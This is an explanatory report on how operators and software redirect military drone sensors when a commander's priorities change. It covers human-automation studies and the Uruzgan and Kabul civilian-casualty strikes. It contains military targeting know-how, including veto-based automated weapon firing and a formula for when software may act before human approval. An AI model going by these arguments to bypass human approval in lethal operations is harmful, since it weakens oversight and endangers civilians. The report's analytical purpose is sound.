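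The operator in these tests entered and modified tasks, so the results support that form of control rather than adjustable weights. Task assignments and routes sometimes "churned", or kept changing, because of the uncertainties of flying outdoors, and this would affect both forms of control. If an operator changes a weight and a drone then turns round, churning makes it hard to tell whether the new priority was the reason. A switching penalty could make the plan steadier.

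### Calling a play

Another way to redirect sensors is to call a "play", a named routine that designers prepared in advance. The operator chooses "watch this road", for example, and the software sets the flight path and points the camera. The idea comes from team sports, where every player knows what to do from one short call.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) tested plays in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, a study involving NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli partners. Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players without military experience, shared either three or five simulated drones during eight-minute missions. One partner watched a building entrance in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles and track military ones. If a vehicle acquired a gun, they had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera and then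 attack it. They also answered chat messages. Either partner could request a drone that the other controlled, but the other had to approve the transfer.

Each pair worked in three ways: manually, with sensor tools, and with plays. In manual mode, they controlled every flight path and camera themselves. The sensor tools showed which drones had a clear view, kept the same area in the picture as a drone moved, and linked cameras so that they pointed at the same spot. The plays had drones watch a place, patrol a route, or prepare an attack by locking the cameras on the target and readying the laser and weapon, but people still had to fire.

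| | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Armed targets attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Seconds to attack in the city | 65 | 32 | 33 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Seconds to answer a message | 28 | 32 | 24 |

Plays had the highest overall score, but not significantly higher than manual control. Their clearest advantage over manual control was speed in the city, where tall buildings and other traffic made it hard to find the target with a second camera. There was no such difference on the road. The overall score did not include speed, so it understates the value of plays when a target may soon disappear.

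However, people answered fewer chat messages when using the plays than in manual mode, which Fern and colleagues see as a possible sign of cognitive tunnelling. An operator might learn from a chat message that the commander's needs have changed, so a faster way to redirect a drone is less useful if it makes the operator more likely to miss that message.

The sensor tools did worst overall, even though participants found them easy to use. The researchers think people could see at once when a play would help, but needed more practice to know when to use the tools. More training might therefore narrow the gap.

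Priorities did not change during these missions. A table that stayed in view listed the points for each job: 50 for attacking an armed target, 20 for tracking a military vehicle and 5 for marking a civilian one. The partners did have to move drones as urgent targets appeared in one area or the other. The study is therefore evidence of how quickly people can carry out a change of priority, but not of how well they decide when to make one.

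A play works better than a weight when the operator knows exactly what should happen and crews do that job often. At 03:40, the operator at the river could call a play to patrol the eastern road and know that a drone would go there. Raising the road's weight would move a drone only if the change were large enough to alter the best plan. However, the operator must consider what the chosen drone will stop watching, because the play is only an instruction to watch the road.

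Adjusting a weight is more useful than calling a play when the change should affect many later decisions. If the commander becomes more interested in enemy movement than in fixed positions, one adjustment can influence every new plan, including plans for targets nobody has found yet. With plays, the operator would have to make a separate call each time something appeared.

Plays are too rigid when the situation calls for something their designers did not expect. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit missions whose tasks change often, unless operators can easily modify the plays. Clare and colleagues likewise suggest that choosing from a fixed list may be too limiting in complex, uncertain missions.

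### Stating the goal in ordinary language

An operator could also describe the new need in words and have software turn it into a task. *Conversational Sensing* (Preece, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2014) presents a system designed for this. It uses controlled English, a restricted form of English that computers can process without ambiguity.

In one example, someone on patrol reports a suspicious black saloon heading south and gives its registration number. The software translates the message into controlled English and asks the person to confirm it. Another program finds that the registration belongs to a suspect's car. The system then creates a high-priority task to locate the car in a named area and looks for a suitable sensor. Depending on the rules, a person may have to authorise the choice. Users can also ask why the system chose one sensor over another.

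In the same example, the software ignores the word "suspicious" because it has no matching concept, although that word explains why the person sent the report. Asking for confirmation gives the person a chance to notice the omission. But Preece and colleagues propose shortening the confirmation messages for small screens, which could make a missing detail harder to spot.

Participants in their pilot experiment described pictures of emergency workers, so the experiment did not test sensor tasking. The software recognised an average of 2.3 concepts, objects or properties in each of the 137 typed descriptions. It awarded points for everything it recognised without checking whether the description was true, so calling a white horse blue would have earned as many points as calling it white. The results show that untrained people could write sentences the software could use, but not that the software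 could direct a drone as they intended.

The 2014 software matched words to a prepared vocabulary. Large language models can handle much freer wording, but Zhao and Lin tested one on a drone without competing demands. A harder test would give operators several competing requirements, change the commander's needs partway through, and compare where the sensors went with what the commander had meant.

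The orders in the MIT experiment would be a good starting point because they were ordinary sentences with second and third priorities, which the tick boxes could not represent. A language model could process "second priority: save fuel" as written, but it would still have to estimate how much weight to give "second".

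## Who should change the priorities when the commander's needs change?

Tick boxes, plays and typed requests all depend on the operator noticing that the commander's needs have changed. An operator with several drones may not notice, or may be too busy to act. Software could do part of this work, because it can read the chat messages and check every feed at once. But the more it does without asking, the more damage it can do by misreading what the commander wants.

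### Four ways to divide the authority

Arrangements differ in who starts a change of priorities, who can stop it and how long they have to do so. They also differ in what happens if nobody responds, which matters most when the operator is busy.

| | Who starts the change | Who can stop it | Time to stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes every change | Operator or commander | The same person or a superior | No fixed limit | Old priorities stay |
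| Management by consent | Software, by proposing it | Operator, by refusing or not answering | Until someone approves it or it expires | Old priorities stay |
| Management by exception | Software, by announcing it | Operator, by vetoing it | A set period, such as 30 seconds | New priorities take effect |
| Software infers the need and acts | Software | Nobody beforehand, though a person may reverse it later | None | New priorities take effect |

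The case for leaving every change to a person is that people know things nobody has entered into the system. The operator at the river may have heard the commander worry about the enemy reserves, and so know why engines to the east matter. A person can also explain afterwards why the bridge went unwatched. If one operator cannot keep up, a force can add another instead of more automation. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that teams of experienced operators generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles, although one operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped.

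Under management by consent, the software detects the need and plans the change, and the operator checks the plan before it takes effect. At 03:40, for example, the software might propose moving a drone from the bridge to the eastern road. If the proposal is bad, the operator loses only the time it takes to refuse it. If nobody answers, the drone stays at the bridge.

Management by exception suits changes that are nearly always right. The operator does not have to approve each one, so a drone does not have to wait while its operator is busy with another. But if the operator does not object, the software cannot distinguish agreement from a missed notice.

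Software that infers the new need and acts on it can respond even when nobody is reachable or the opportunity lasts only a few seconds. It might read the patrol's report, connect it with the commander's earlier questions about the reserves, and send a drone east at once. If it infers the wrong need, people may not find out until they need information from the bridge.

### Approving, vetoing and correcting

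In an early experiment, Ruff and colleagues (2002) had operators supervise several simulated vehicles in a search for targets. Porat and colleagues report that management by consent had clear advantages over both manual control and management by exception. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, suggest that manual control gave operators no relief, while management by exception left them too detached from the decisions to step in well.

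They did not find that advantage in their own experiment. Forty-one people worked with four simulated drones in five-minute missions, classifying soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. The software's classifications were about 92 percent reliable. People did equally well whether they had to approve each classification or the software recorded it without waiting for approval. With either method, they did better, and had less stress and a lower workload, than with manual classification or software that only gave advice.

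Rebensky and colleagues call the version that did not wait for approval "veto", although people could only correct its decisions afterwards. A label on a map is still useful if someone corrects it a minute late, but if a drone leaves a bridge, a later correction cannot recover what it failed to film there.

An MIT experiment gives some support to management by exception. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a timetable. Everyone completed two 30-minute missions, one with seven changes to the plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each level of automation:

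- a table of upcoming tasks and deadlines
- a colour-coded timeline with the same information
- the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and suggestions for delaying tasks
- the timeline, plus software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' notice.

With seven changes, the level of automation made no significant difference to the mission score. With 13, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group that received suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think the suggestions backfired because people tried to rearrange the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next problem.

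The experiment did not compare exception with consent, because no group had software that prepared a shot and waited for approval. The veto group also had less to do, since everyone else had to arm and fire each weapon by hand. People at every level had to change the plan themselves. The results therefore support delegating routine steps once a person has set the plan, but they are weak evidence for letting software change it.

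Some of the changes cancelled a target. The new order arrived as a chat message with a warning sound, and the operator had to remove the target from the drone's plan. The drones wrongly destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier mission. The report's summary links these errors to the veto level, but the difference between levels was not significant. Even so, if the operator missed the message, the software would attack the cancelled target on schedule. A sensor planner that acts unless stopped has the same weakness whenever the commander's new orders reach the operator but not the software.

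Vetoing also took effort. The veto group answered routine chat questions about as slowly as the group with only a table, which suggests they had little attention left for news from the commander. Across all levels, 63 percent of the drones' waiting time in the quieter mission and 72 percent in the busier one occurred because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Software could therefore save time by pointing out when a change was needed, even if a person made every decision.

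### Automating the allocation of sensors

Calhoun and colleagues came closer to sensor prioritisation in experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reviewed in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013). When new imaging tasks arrived, participants divided them among several simulated drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. Each step could be highly automated or leave more of the choices to the participant.

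People finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, similar levels also improved performance on several tasks. The researchers attribute the worse performance with differing levels to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, an operator who has to approve every assignment but not every route might wait for the software to finish a job that the operator is supposed to do.

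How carefully people checked high automation varied between two tests. In the earlier test, they spent time verifying the routes it proposed, which slowed them down. In the follow-up, they became complacent and missed a routing error after a run of correct routes.

Requiring an operator's consent to each change causes problems when the software proposes changes too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could raise operators' workload and worsen the whole system's performance. Operators also differed on when to accept a new plan. Software that proposes a change every time its estimates move slightly may therefore take up operators' attention instead of saving it.

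Long missions also weaken consent. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Software recommended answers to two kinds of image task, and the students had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change each one. The recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for one group and 86.7 percent for the other. On the harder task, telling enemy tanks from similar friendly ones, the students' accuracy fell over time, especially with the less reliable software.

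On the harder task, people accepted fewer of the software's answers as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired people to accept more to save effort. But their decisions still became less accurate, so an operator's approval may be less of a safeguard after two hours than at the start of a shift.

### Changing the amount of automation during a mission

A force can change the arrangement during a mission. In adaptable automation a person changes how much the machine does, and in adaptive automation the machine changes it. An adaptive system might require the operator's consent while the operator has time and switch to management by exception when the operator falls behind.

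Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a simple version of adaptive automation. Sixteen people supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions while answering messages and watching a map for units that moved. Halfway through some missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

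In the second half of each mission, people noticed 22.6 percent of the changes without the software, 42.9 percent when it always switched on and 57.8 percent when it was adaptive. Automating one task clearly left people more attention for another. The advantage of adaptive software is harder to explain, because it switched on in 60 of its 64 missions, at the same halfway point as the software that always switched on. People therefore received almost the same help in both conditions.

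Later experiments at the Air Force laboratory also found that adaptive automation worked better than a fixed level. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) then tested whether this was because the changes in level were triggered by performance. The level changed according to performance for some of their 24 participants and on a timetable for the rest. The two groups performed about equally well. The performance-based system made more changes, so the groups differed in more than the trigger, but the earlier benefit may have come from the changes themselves keeping people alert.

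Other systems use events as triggers, such as the appearance of a particular threat. These triggers are easy to connect to a commander's plan, but someone has to anticipate the event, and the trigger doesn't depend on whether the operator needs help. Measures such as heart rate could indicate when the operator does. The number of vehicles would be a poor substitute, because *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports that workload stayed high after a swarm slowly shrank.

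Having software take over tasks when the operator is overloaded is especially risky when the task is setting priorities. Operators are often busiest just after the situation changes, which is also when the software's priorities are most likely to be out of date. If the software takes over then, it may reduce the operator's workload but carry out the wrong plan. It would be safer for it to take over work that does not depend on the new priorities, such as checking the drones' fuel.

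This is one argument for letting people choose when automation takes over. Another is that choosing may keep them involved. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which people who set the level of automation themselves were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes than people using adaptive automation, though slightly slower at analysing images. The drawback of letting people choose is that an overloaded operator has to find time to ask for help.

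More extraverted participants tended to let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred that it wait for their consent. The amount of checking could therefore depend on who was on shift, which is a reason for the commander to set limits on operators' choices.

### A new question or a better view

Sometimes the commander has a new question. At other times the question stays the same, but cloud, jamming or a moving target makes a different sensor more useful for answering it. An obvious rule would leave new questions to people and let software find the best way to answer existing ones.

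There is a good case for this rule. Only the commander knows whether a decision has changed, and software can compare routes and camera angles faster than any person. Rebensky and colleagues cite a proposal from 2000 that gathering and analysing information can be highly automated, but decisions with grave consequences should be less automated. The rule also avoids the mismatch that slowed people down in the Air Force experiments, because software would both assign the drones and route them.

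When sensors are scarce, it is harder to separate reassigning a sensor from changing the commander's priorities. Suppose cloud hides the bridge from the video drone, so the software sends the radar drone that had been watching the artillery. The commander's question about the bridge has not changed, but no drone is watching the artillery any more. The radar may also show that vehicles are crossing without showing whose they are, which leaves part of the commander's question unanswered.

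Widening the search from armoured vehicles to all vehicles, including lorries, is a better way to find the enemy reserves, which is what the commander wanted all along. But it changes the written requirement, so it looks like a new priority. A strict rule against the software changing priorities would therefore stop it from correcting the staff's mistake.

Broad questions are harder still. If the commander has asked about "anything that could threaten the crossing", sending a drone to investigate the engines helps answer that question. But the software has also now ranked the reserves above the bridge, a priority the commander never stated.

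A more practical test for whether a change needs human approval is whether anyone would lose information they were relying on. Software could change a route or swap two cameras by itself as long as every requirement was still met to the quality requested. A change that took a sensor away from somebody, whatever prompted it, would need approval from a person with authority over both the requirement losing the sensor and the one gaining it. That person may be the collection operations manager rather than the operator.

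When every drone is in use, moving almost any of them takes it away from someone, so the people with authority could receive more proposals than they can read. Commanders can reduce the number by stating in advance which requirements the software may interrupt, and for how long.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense for software to act before a person has checked. Let q be the chance that the software has understood the commander's need correctly, and d the chance that waiting for a person will lose the observation. G is the gain from a correct change, and L is the loss from a mistaken one. Acting at once is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average. Waiting for a person who catches every mistake is worth q(1 − d)G. Acting at once is therefore better when:

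q × d × G > (1 − q) × L

Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time and a mistake costs as much as a correct change gains. If waiting has a 10 percent chance of losing the observation, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.10, so the software should wait. If the chance of losing it is 50 percent, the left side rises to 0.45 and the software should act. If a mistake also costs five times as much as a correct change gains, the right side rises to 0.50 and waiting is better again. (All these figures are invented.)

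The time available affects d. A convoy about to enter a wood may be out of sight in a minute, while a dug-in gun will probably still be there in an hour. The loss, L, depends on what the sensor stops watching and whether it can collect the missed information later. A drone that returns to a bridge can show whether soldiers are there now, but not whether a patrol crossed while it was away.

The q in the calculation is the chance that the commander would want the change, which is easy to confuse with the detection software's confidence. The software might be 99 percent sure that it has found lorries, but that figure doesn't measure whether the commander cares about them. q is much harder to estimate because few missions leave a record of what the commander would have said.

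A veto period reduces the expected loss only if somebody uses it to stop mistaken changes. In the last example, an operator who stopped half of them would cut the right side from 0.50 to 0.25, which would make it worthwhile to act unless vetoed, provided the veto period took little time. An operator who was looking at another drone would not reduce the loss. The calculation also overrates the person who gives consent by assuming perfect judgment, which the students in the two-hour experiment did not have.

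A broken data link gives a drone one reason to act without approval and one reason not to. If the drone cannot reach anyone, waiting for approval will almost certainly lose a brief opportunity, so d is close to 1. But the drone also stops receiving new orders, and q falls as its information about the commander's needs goes out of date. If a mistake does five times as much harm as a correct decision does good, acting is worthwhile only while q is above about 0.83. The longer a drone has been out of contact, the less it should depart from its orders.

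### Seconds, minutes and hours

Suppose a drone is following a convoy that splits at a fork, and both groups will be under trees in ten seconds. The operator does not have time to approve the software's choice of which group to follow, or to veto it usefully. The software should follow a rule that a person approved earlier, such as staying with the vehicles heading for the river, and tell the operator which group it lost. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, call this "anticipatory" oversight, because people set the limits before the software decides.

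The engines at 03:40 leave more time, because vehicles eight kilometres away take 16 minutes to reach the river at 30 kilometres an hour. An operator can check a proposal in well under a minute, so management by consent adds little delay. If the operator does not answer, the software should pass the proposal to someone else rather than leave the bridge unwatched, since the battalion may be about to cross it. If another sensor could cover the bridge, moving the drone would be much less risky, and it would be reasonable to do so after a one-minute veto period.

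Now suppose the commander postpones the crossing until the following night and asks where the enemy will move its guns in the meantime. This changes most of the list, and the staff have hours to rewrite it, so they should do it themselves. Software that guessed the new priorities from the chat messages would save a few minutes but might send all three drones to the wrong places. Software would be more useful for pointing out requests that only made sense if the battalion crossed on the original night, and for assigning the drones once the staff had agreed on the new list.

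### What forces have and what they plan

Ukraine's DELTA system, which is in daily use, leaves these decisions to local commanders and drone crews. *GURU* cites a 2019 account by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which each US military drone normally had at least one operator. In demonstrations rather than routine operations, DARPA's CODE programme instead had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

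In August 2026 the US Air Force's intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Max Pearson, described tests of predictive sensor cueing, software that tries to work out where sensors should look next. According to AFCEA's *Intelligence Illuminates the Complex Environment, Especially for Long-Range Kill Chains*, the tests run data from live sensors through target-recognition software and send out the detections automatically, to keep track of important targets for long-range weapons. This is closer to finding a better view than to deciding what the commander wants, although following one target may still mean leaving another.

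*Defense Leaders Race to Turn Data Surge Into Faster Intelligence* (Bennet, 2026) describes the same experiments. Neither article explains whether a person has to approve each cue or can veto it. Bennet also reports that Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that analytical tools do not always work well together and that useful intelligence remains in disconnected systems. Software cannot infer a commander's new need from a message held in a system it cannot access.

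The US Army's plans are at an earlier stage. Its *Sensing & Counter-Sensing* (2025) includes an initiative called Smart Sensing, which would dynamically task the best available sensors to fill gaps and take advantage of opportunities. The Army expects decisions "at machine speed" and poor communications, but the document does not specify which decisions people would still make. In August 2026, Breaking Defense's *Army leaders drafting ‘guiding document’ to ask industry for new intelligence tools* reported that senior leaders were about to review a description of the Army's intelligence problems, including sensing and collection. Companies would then propose solutions.

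Swarms make it impractical for a person to approve every change. DARPA's OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* proposes that people set the mission's aims and limits, authorise important actions and deal with exceptions while the aircraft handle the rest. But when and how operators should check a plan and step in is a "central bottleneck", according to *HECTOR* (2026). If they cannot do so while the plan is running, they may have to steer the robots by hand, which becomes unworkable as the fleet grows.

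Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour a central command post, with a backup post and several communication paths, for missions where failure would have severe consequences. They base this on a qualitative comparison of published work rather than a new experiment. An operator at the central post can watch the whole swarm and change its priorities. In a decentralised swarm, where the vehicles coordinate among themselves, the mission can continue when the link to the operator fails, but people find it very hard to follow or change what the swarm is doing in real time. They can set limits before launch or review the results afterwards. If the commander's needs change during the mission, the swarm may keep collecting data for the old priorities until it returns.

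## What is overlooked when sensors follow the priorities, and what do the rules require?

Sensors that follow outdated priorities still send back reports, and those reports can make the priorities look right. If the battalion's three drones spend the night over the bridges and the ford, the staff will have plenty of reports from those crossings by morning and none from the eastern road, because no drone watched it. That can look like a good reason to keep watching the crossings.

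### How a priority confirms itself

The process is a loop:

1. Staff give a place or an object a high priority, sometimes on thin evidence.
2. A sensor goes there and stops watching somewhere else.
3. The sensor returns evidence about what it is watching, since it cannot return evidence about anything else.
4. Staff or software treat the new reports as a sign that the place matters, and raise its priority.
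5. The higher priority keeps the sensor there or brings another one.

Suppose the ford and the road are equally busy, and a drone watching either has a 30 percent chance each hour of seeing something worth reporting. The ford has a weight of 0.51 and the road 0.49. The only available drone goes wherever the weight is higher, and each report adds 0.05 to the weight of the place it came from. After ten hours, the drone has sent no reports from the road and about three from the ford, which have raised the ford's weight to 0.66. At the start, staff could have moved the drone by adding slightly more than 0.02 to the road's weight. Now they would have to add more than 0.17, although the ford is no more important than before.

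Dividing the number of reports by the hours of watching would help. Three reports in ten hours is a rate of 0.3 an hour, but if a road was never watched, the lack of reports gives no information about it. A map that shows only the reports doesn't show which roads were watched.

People can also hold on to a wrong idea even when the camera is pointed at the right place. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already expects. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a car belongs to attackers, then sees the driver do eight unrelated things, each of which 90 percent of attackers and 80 percent of ordinary drivers would do. The chance should rise to only about 22 percent. If the team treats each action as twice as likely to come from an attacker, it ends up 97 percent sure, and sending the drone somewhere else would not correct that mistake.

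A narrow camera view and a short list of detection targets can both hide civilians. A camera zoomed in to look for rifles shows little of the street around the men in view, and software set to detect vehicles gives no alert for a child. Unexpected threats, such as reserves travelling in lorries, are easy to miss for the same reasons.

An enemy can also exploit the loop by placing a few dummy guns near the ford. Reports of the guns would raise the ford's weight and keep the drones there, so the real reserves could use the road without being well hidden.

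### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Several miles away, three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. American helicopters attacked the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

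The pictures came mainly from one Predator drone, whose crew was in Nevada. It supplied infrared video and, after sunrise, colour video. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that cites the military's investigation file page by page, describes who else was watching. A gunship followed the vehicles until it ran short of fuel at 05:34. Imagery analysts in Florida, known as screeners, and staff at operations centres in Kandahar and Bagram watched the Predator's video, but the helicopter crews did not have access to it.

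The ground commander had to decide whether to attack, but he could not see the vehicles. He relied on what the Predator crew told his air controller by radio and on intercepted radio messages about fighters gathering nearby. The crew tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

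Holder (2021) writes in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for the British campaign group Article 36, that those involved looked for what they had to establish to justify an attack: weapons, "military-aged males", and movements they could describe as tactical manoeuvring or flanking. Holder argues that this encouraged them to ask whether the evidence met the criteria for a strike instead of who was in the vehicles.

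The crew's conversation gives that argument some support. When the crew could not see weapons, they suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes or had left them in the vehicles. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took that as a sign that they were Taliban.

The crew received evidence against its view. Between 05:36 and 05:38, the screeners reported one child and then two. The crew doubted them, and the pilot told the air controller about two "possible children". Shortly before 07:00, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. At 07:10 a screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from American forces to be flanking them. The Predator crew never passed this assessment to the air controller. After 07:30, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs, the screeners changed their count of children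 to one adolescent. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the surveillance began and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked.

A military lawyer at Kandahar also watched the video and saw no hostile act or hostile intent, though he was less consistent when investigators later asked him whether the vehicles were an imminent threat. The operations centre decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander did not know about that plan and cleared an attack by the helicopters already supporting him. He told investigators he had informed Kandahar first, but the duty captain there said the centre would have stopped the attack if it had known.

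The drone crew failed to recognise that women were in the vehicles. A military spokesman quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* said the operators could see only the people in the back of the pickup and should have reported their uncertainty. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children.

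Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the Predator crew for reporting inaccurately and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation and give the ground commander the evidence he needed. The drone filmed the vehicles the whole time, and its video contained some of the evidence that should have raised doubts. McHale did not attribute the deaths to pointing the drone in the wrong direction.

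Holder goes too far in concluding that nobody considered the possibility that the passengers were not insurgents. The screeners doubted that the passengers were attacking, and the lawyer doubted that they were a legitimate target. The larger failure was that these doubts did not reach the ground commander. The case still shows a limit of sensing from the air, because no camera on that drone could see inside the closed vehicles. Stopping and searching them, as the staff in Kandahar intended, would have shown whether the passengers were insurgents.

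### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi. The military had followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours, believing it carried a bomb.

This time the forces had more sensors. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that as many as six Reaper drones had watched one compound that intelligence linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Over 36 hours, commanders had also received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted with the drone footage. Several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Afghanistan.

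At 08:52 a white Corolla arrived at the compound. Two men got out and collected a bag, and drones followed the car when it left. The bag seemed especially suspicious because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. During the day, the team watching the video saw men carry bags and jugs and load the boot with what the team took to be explosives. At 16:51 the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a missile hit it two minutes later.

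The strike team reported two adult men at the scene and missed the children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that the video, when studied carefully, showed a child there two minutes before the launch. He said the child was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The camera was pointing at the courtyard, but the people watching the video were concentrating on the car.

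They also missed the car they had set out to find. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quoted Said as saying that US forces "never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla". McKenzie acknowledged that they had followed many other people less closely because resources were limited. This comes closer than the Uruzgan case to a loop in which sensor priorities shape the evidence used to confirm them. US forces sent the drones to a compound based on intelligence, a car looked suspicious because of the compound, and following it produced hours of evidence about that car and little about others.

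Even so, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the public summary of a classified report, attributes the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, not to how the drones were allocated. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly linked to a particular house and car. The teams operating the drones could add context only through a chat system, which made it harder for them to correct the strike team's view.

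It is also unclear whether a different allocation would have found the other Corolla. The day after the strike, attackers fired rockets at the airport from the compound where the surveillance had begun. Following the car may have drawn attention away from this threat, but McKenzie did not say whether any drone was still watching the compound.

McKenzie argued that later strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time to study a target's usual movements and contacts (its "pattern of life"). Said warned against drawing general conclusions from such an unusual strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions this distinction between Kabul and other strikes, because Said's own account raises doubts about how US forces choose drone targets in general. More time would help if someone used it to test other explanations. Eight hours of watching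 did not correct the mistake in Kabul because the team took ordinary errands as further signs of an attack.

### Three remedies and what they cost

A force can keep some sensor time for general search, so that places can be observed even without earlier reports about them. This leaves less time for known requirements. In the example of the ford and the road, a drone needs about seven hours over the road to have a 90 percent chance of seeing something. Those seven hours take almost three days to accumulate if the drone spends a tenth of its time there. They take 21 hours if it spends a third of its time there, but the ford then goes unwatched for seven of those 21 hours.

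A small fixed share would therefore be too slow to detect a crossing before dawn. The reserve would be better used on places where a surprise would do the most harm or that no sensor has seen recently. Varying the times of these looks would make it harder for an enemy to move between them.

The risk of looking away from a target also depends on how many sensors there are. In Kabul, one of the six drones might have kept a wider view of the streets and courtyards around the car. In Uruzgan, after the gunship left, the crew risked losing the vehicles if they looked elsewhere. They could have zoomed out, but they would have seen the people they were trying to identify in less detail.

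Another remedy is a second team that looks for evidence against the main team's conclusion. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general's public summary recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias. Nightingale reported in *Pentagon watchdog investigation finds no evidence of misconduct in Afghan airstrike* that one proposal was to have people present whose job was to question the strike team's conclusions. Such a team needs skilled analysts, who are already scarce, and questioning conclusions takes time. In Kabul, the team would have had about two minutes to spot the child, raise the alarm and stop the launch.

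The screeners in Uruzgan show why adding people may not be enough. Their unit had doubled the staff in every position, and they found contrary evidence. But they could send it only to the operations centre and the Predator crew, and the crew decided what to tell the air controller. The sensor operator was already complaining about their reports of children. A second team needs a direct line to whoever authorises the strike. It also needs the right to request a different view, since people watching the same narrow picture cannot see what lies outside it. But each request interrupts the main team, and people will stop listening to a second team that objects too often.

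The third remedy is to review what sensors collected by chance, such as a street that a drone filmed on its way to the ford. This can reveal activity that nobody had asked about and show how much the staff and software miss. In Kabul, the strike team reviewed its video after hearing reports of civilian casualties and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. The finding led to a formal investigation within a day, but the review came too late to save the people in the courtyard.

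A force could review samples of footage regularly instead of waiting for something to go wrong, but the volume makes this difficult. If each of DELTA's 75,000 daily video streams lasted 20 minutes, watching 1 percent of them would take 250 hours. Chance footage also comes mostly from places near existing targets and along the routes to them, so it cannot replace a deliberate look at a place that no drone has visited.

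The Intercept quotes the political scientist Micah Zenko as saying that investigators had recommended similar changes many times after earlier mistakes. Zenko thinks these recommendations neglect the larger problem of poor intelligence. None of the three remedies would fix a bad tip, although general search and a second team could make people more likely to discover that it was bad.

### What the law requires before an attack

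The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The treaty binds the United Kingdom. The United States is not a party, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

"Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The standard does not require certainty or the use of every sensor in the area. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. It also said that commanders have some discretion about which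 resources to use.

The duty to verify applies to attacks, so a drone that is only helping a battalion choose a crossing does not have to search every house for civilians. Once the staff consider firing on the convoy, the law affects where the drone should look. Finding military lorries is no longer enough if it is practical to check who is inside them and who is nearby. If a spare drone could do that in two minutes and the convoy is 16 minutes away, the commander would struggle to justify not using it. Not using it might be justified if the drone were protecting troops under fire.

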